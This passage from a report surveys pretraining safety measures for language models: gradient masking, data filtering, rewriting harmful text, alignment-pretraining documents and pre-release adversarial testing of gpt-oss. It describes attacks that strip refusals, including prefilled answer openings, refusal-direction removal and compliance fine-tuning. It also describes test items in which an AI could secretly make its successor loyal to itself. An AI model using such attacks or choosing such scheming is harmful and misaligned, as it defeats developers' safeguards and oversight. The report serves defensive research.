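| Dangerous | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Harmless | All but the reserved ones | All but the reserved ones |
| Uncertain | All | All |

Suppose a model has three weights and the third is reserved for virology. A passage on virology produces the gradient (0.4, −0.2, 0.3). Masking turns it into (0, 0, 0.3), so only the third weight changes. Harmless text trains the model to work with the third weight set to zero, which prepares it for that weight's deletion.

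The method also removes much of what a model learns from dangerous text that nobody labelled. Once the reserved weights have specialised in a subject, training on new text about it mostly changes those weights. In one experiment, the team trained a model on English and Spanish stories, left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, and tried to remove the Spanish. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

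In a more realistic test, the team trained a model of 254 million weights on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. They then fine-tuned it on a mixture that was half biology until it had relearned the subject. The masked model took 350 steps, compared with 50 for a model treated with RMU. A model trained without biology articles took 325 steps. Filtering out medicine, chemistry and the environment as well raised this to 350, but the model lost more of its knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than it did with masking. Masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by about as much as a 5% cut in computing would.

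A developer can also get two models from one training run by keeping a copy from before the deletion. Anthropic sells Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with the same weights but different safeguards. With masking, the public version wouldn't contain the dangerous knowledge, so jailbreaking or stealing it would reveal less. Shilov and colleagues consider this a promising use, but their models are thousands of times smaller than the leading ones, and they tested the method on Spanish and ordinary biology rather than weapons knowledge.

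The method is much less effective on a finished model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move hazardous knowledge into new, removable "experts" (sections of a model that handle only some of its input). With gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP after the researchers deleted the new experts. Masking had kept new hazardous knowledge out of the original weights but had not removed what was already there. The full method adds steps to draw out existing knowledge but still needs a final round of cleaning.

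However, masking during pretraining could make later unlearning less harmful. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared six models trained with masking for different shares of their training, from none to all. Masking separated the models' internal representations of biology from those of other subjects. The more two subjects overlap inside a model, the more unlearning one damages the other.

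### Rewriting harmful text

Filtering is less useful for shaping behaviour, so in *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) both filtered and rewrote harmful web pages. They scored pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had a language model turn harmful ones into safer material that kept the facts. For example, a page about postcards of lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The most harmful pages became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and the team turned those dialogues into articles on ethics.

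They also scattered a tag meaning "potentially unsafe" through harmful passages, which taught the model to expect the tag in such text. When the model answers, a procedure called SafeBeam develops several possible continuations at once and discards those in which the tag has become most likely.

The resulting model, SafeLM, has 1.7 billion weights. Attacks on it succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%. It scored no worse on standard tests of ability but refused somewhat more harmless requests. The gains carried over to models the team had fine-tuned on harmless data. The results against deliberate attacks are weaker. O'Brien and colleagues tested several models from the same project and found that a version trained on filtered data wasn't consistently harder to fine-tune for harm than an unfiltered one. The filtered version was also vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of the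 unwanted behaviour.

### When to introduce safety material

Some of the same researchers later tested whether it matters when this material is added during pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. One model got the rewritten text and refusals from the start. Two others started with only safe text and got the safety material later, one after 20% of its training and the other after 60%. A fourth was trained only on safe text.

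With ordinary text generation, the models trained on the material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest immediately after pretraining, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. Models for which the material was introduced partway through also did best after post-training. The differences were clearest after the team fine-tuned the models on school maths problems, when the model that started on the material at about 20% was the safest. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn safety lessons more deeply once it has a general grasp of language, but they didn't test that explanation.

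SafeBeam generally worked best when training included the tags from the beginning, probably because the model had longer to learn what they mean. However, it resisted one set of automated jailbreaks, optimised against each model, better when the tags were introduced later. With ordinary generation, the timing made no noticeable difference to how well the models resisted those jailbreaks.

Introducing safety material later also meant using less of it, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from quantity. Quantity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the model trained on the most safety material wasn't always the safest. General ability hardly varied, with average scores between 35.6% and 37.2%.

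### Documents about well-behaved AIs

Pretraining data also includes a great deal of text about AI, including research on deceptive models and fiction about machines that turn on people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text affects how a model behaves as an assistant. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on the same general data and varied only the material about AI. One model got extra documents, about 1% of its training data, in which AIs face high-stakes choices and act well, and another got documents in which they act badly. The team filtered most discussion of AI out of a third model's data.

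The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The added documents described situations like those in about two-thirds of the questions. The team left the rest out of the documents to see whether the effect would spread to them. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training.

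| Pretraining data | Questions like those in the documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the effect spread to situations that the documents hadn't covered.

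Much of the difference survived post-training. All the models received the same post-training, on more than two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The test afterwards included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%. That gap of 25 percentage points was down from 36 before post-training. The effect also lasted through further training on harmless material, but it didn't prevent emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training on something like insecure code.

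After post-training, the model trained on text about misaligned AIs behaved better than the model trained on unfiltered data. This is hard to explain if models simply imitate their training data. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may more easily correct behaviour that a model has already learned to represent clearly.

The gap might also narrow with better post-training. The safety examples used in post-training mostly covered misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, not deception or power-seeking. The training also left out methods now common at leading companies, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The models weren't capable enough to work as agents, so they were tested on choices between two written options, which is a weak test of conduct.

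Adding the good examples only at the very end of pretraining gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout. The late version took one billion tokens of extra training after the original 550 billion. This is the most useful finding for a released model, because its developer could go back to the pretrained version, train it on the good examples, repeat post-training and release the result as an update. The updated model would lose a little ability, as average scores on seven tests fell by two to four points across the versions with good examples.

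### Ways around built-in safety

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Supplying text to the model adds limited danger when the information is easy to find, because the person could read it without the model. A provider that hosts the model could even use this ability to serve vetted users, by giving only them access to a database of sensitive research.

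Much useful science can also be used to cause harm, and no filter can cleanly separate useful knowledge from dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues avoided deciding what to remove by taking WMDP's topics as their target. A company filtering data for a real product would have to decide how much virology its model may learn, and vaccine researchers would lose access to whatever the company left out. The company could adjust a guard to make exceptions for them at any time, but restoring filtered knowledge takes more training.

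An attacker may not need to train a model to make it comply. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports tests of two attacks that take little compute. One combined malicious instructions with a prewritten opening for the model's answer, and the other removed the model's internal refusal direction. The tests covered an ordinary Qwen3.5 model with nine billion weights, the safety-pretrained SafeLM, and a small Llama 3.2 model with a self-destructing safeguard, which is meant to ruin the model if someone trains it for harm. Both attacks led to substantially more harmful answers.

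SafeLM's failure fits Qi and colleagues' finding that ordinary safety training depends heavily on how an answer begins. Refusals learned in pretraining may be harder to lose by accident, but an attacker can still remove them. The test measured harmful answers, so it doesn't show how much dangerous knowledge any of the models had. Without refusals, a model trained on filtered data would attempt an answer but would still lack the facts.

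### Testing durability before release

OpenAI tested how durable gpt-oss-120b's safeguards were by attacking the model before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had expert staff, good training data and millions of dollars for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The team then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in hacking, using practice puzzles from security competitions.

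The biology version beat OpenAI's o3, a closed model, by one point on one of four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking version scored below o3 too, and none of the models could break into a simulated network without hints. According to OpenAI's model card, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that neither version had reached "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

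The study also provides rare evidence on data filtering in a commercial model. Besides filtering out hazardous biology, OpenAI had roughly halved several of the biology datasets used to pretrain gpt-oss. The team found no clear difference in biology scores between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data hadn't been halved. Halving a dataset still leaves a model many chances to learn each fact, which may explain why O'Brien and colleagues got a much larger effect by removing nearly everything on their subject.

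An attacker could still do better than OpenAI's team did. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and that they didn't put back the documents OpenAI had filtered out. They also compared their fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open-weight models that hadn't been fine-tuned in the same way, which understates what the other models could do.

OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss partly because it found that the model added little to the risk from models already available. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on that comparison alone, because a series of open-weight releases could reach a dangerous level even if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Developers therefore also need an absolute limit on risk, and a model that exceeds it after this kind of attack should stay on the developer's own servers.

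### Comparing the five approaches

Pretraining measures protect only the next model and whatever people make from it. A developer who finds a fault in a model already in use has to rely on the other approaches until a replacement is ready.

No controlled experiment has applied all five approaches (patches, unlearning, guards, withdrawal and pretraining measures) to the same model and attacked them in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, and Shilov and colleagues compared masking with filtering and RMU. The table below draws on separate studies, so its durability entries are rough.

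| Approach | Property supplied | Copies reached | Durability | Cost | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training patch | Refusal, and sometimes better conduct | All hosted copies; downloaded copies and descendants only if someone applies it | Low once others hold the weights | As little as a few dollars of computing, plus much more for testing | Hours to train, longer to test |
| Unlearning | Less usable dangerous knowledge | Same as a training patch | Low, as retraining usually restores the knowledge; distillation resists better | Low for RMU; up to 80% of a new pretraining run for the strongest distillation | Short for RMU; close to that of a new model for distillation |
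| Guard | Blocking of dangerous requests and answers | All use through a host that runs it; private copies only if the user installs it | Good on a host's servers if the host keeps updating it; none if the user leaves it out | Extra computing, and some harmless requests blocked | Under three weeks for the June 2026 fix to Fable 5 |
| Withdrawal | An end to all use, harmful or not | All copies on the host's servers; no private copies | Complete for future use on those servers | Loss of every harmless use | About a day or less |
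| Pretraining measures | Filtering and masking: absence of chosen knowledge. Added documents: refusal and better conduct | Every copy of the next model; no existing copies | Filtering and masking: the best so far against fine-tuning, but not against text in the prompt. Added documents: partly survive post-training, weak against tampering | About 1% extra computing for document filtering or 5% for masking, on top of a new pretraining run | Weeks or months; less for documents added at the end |
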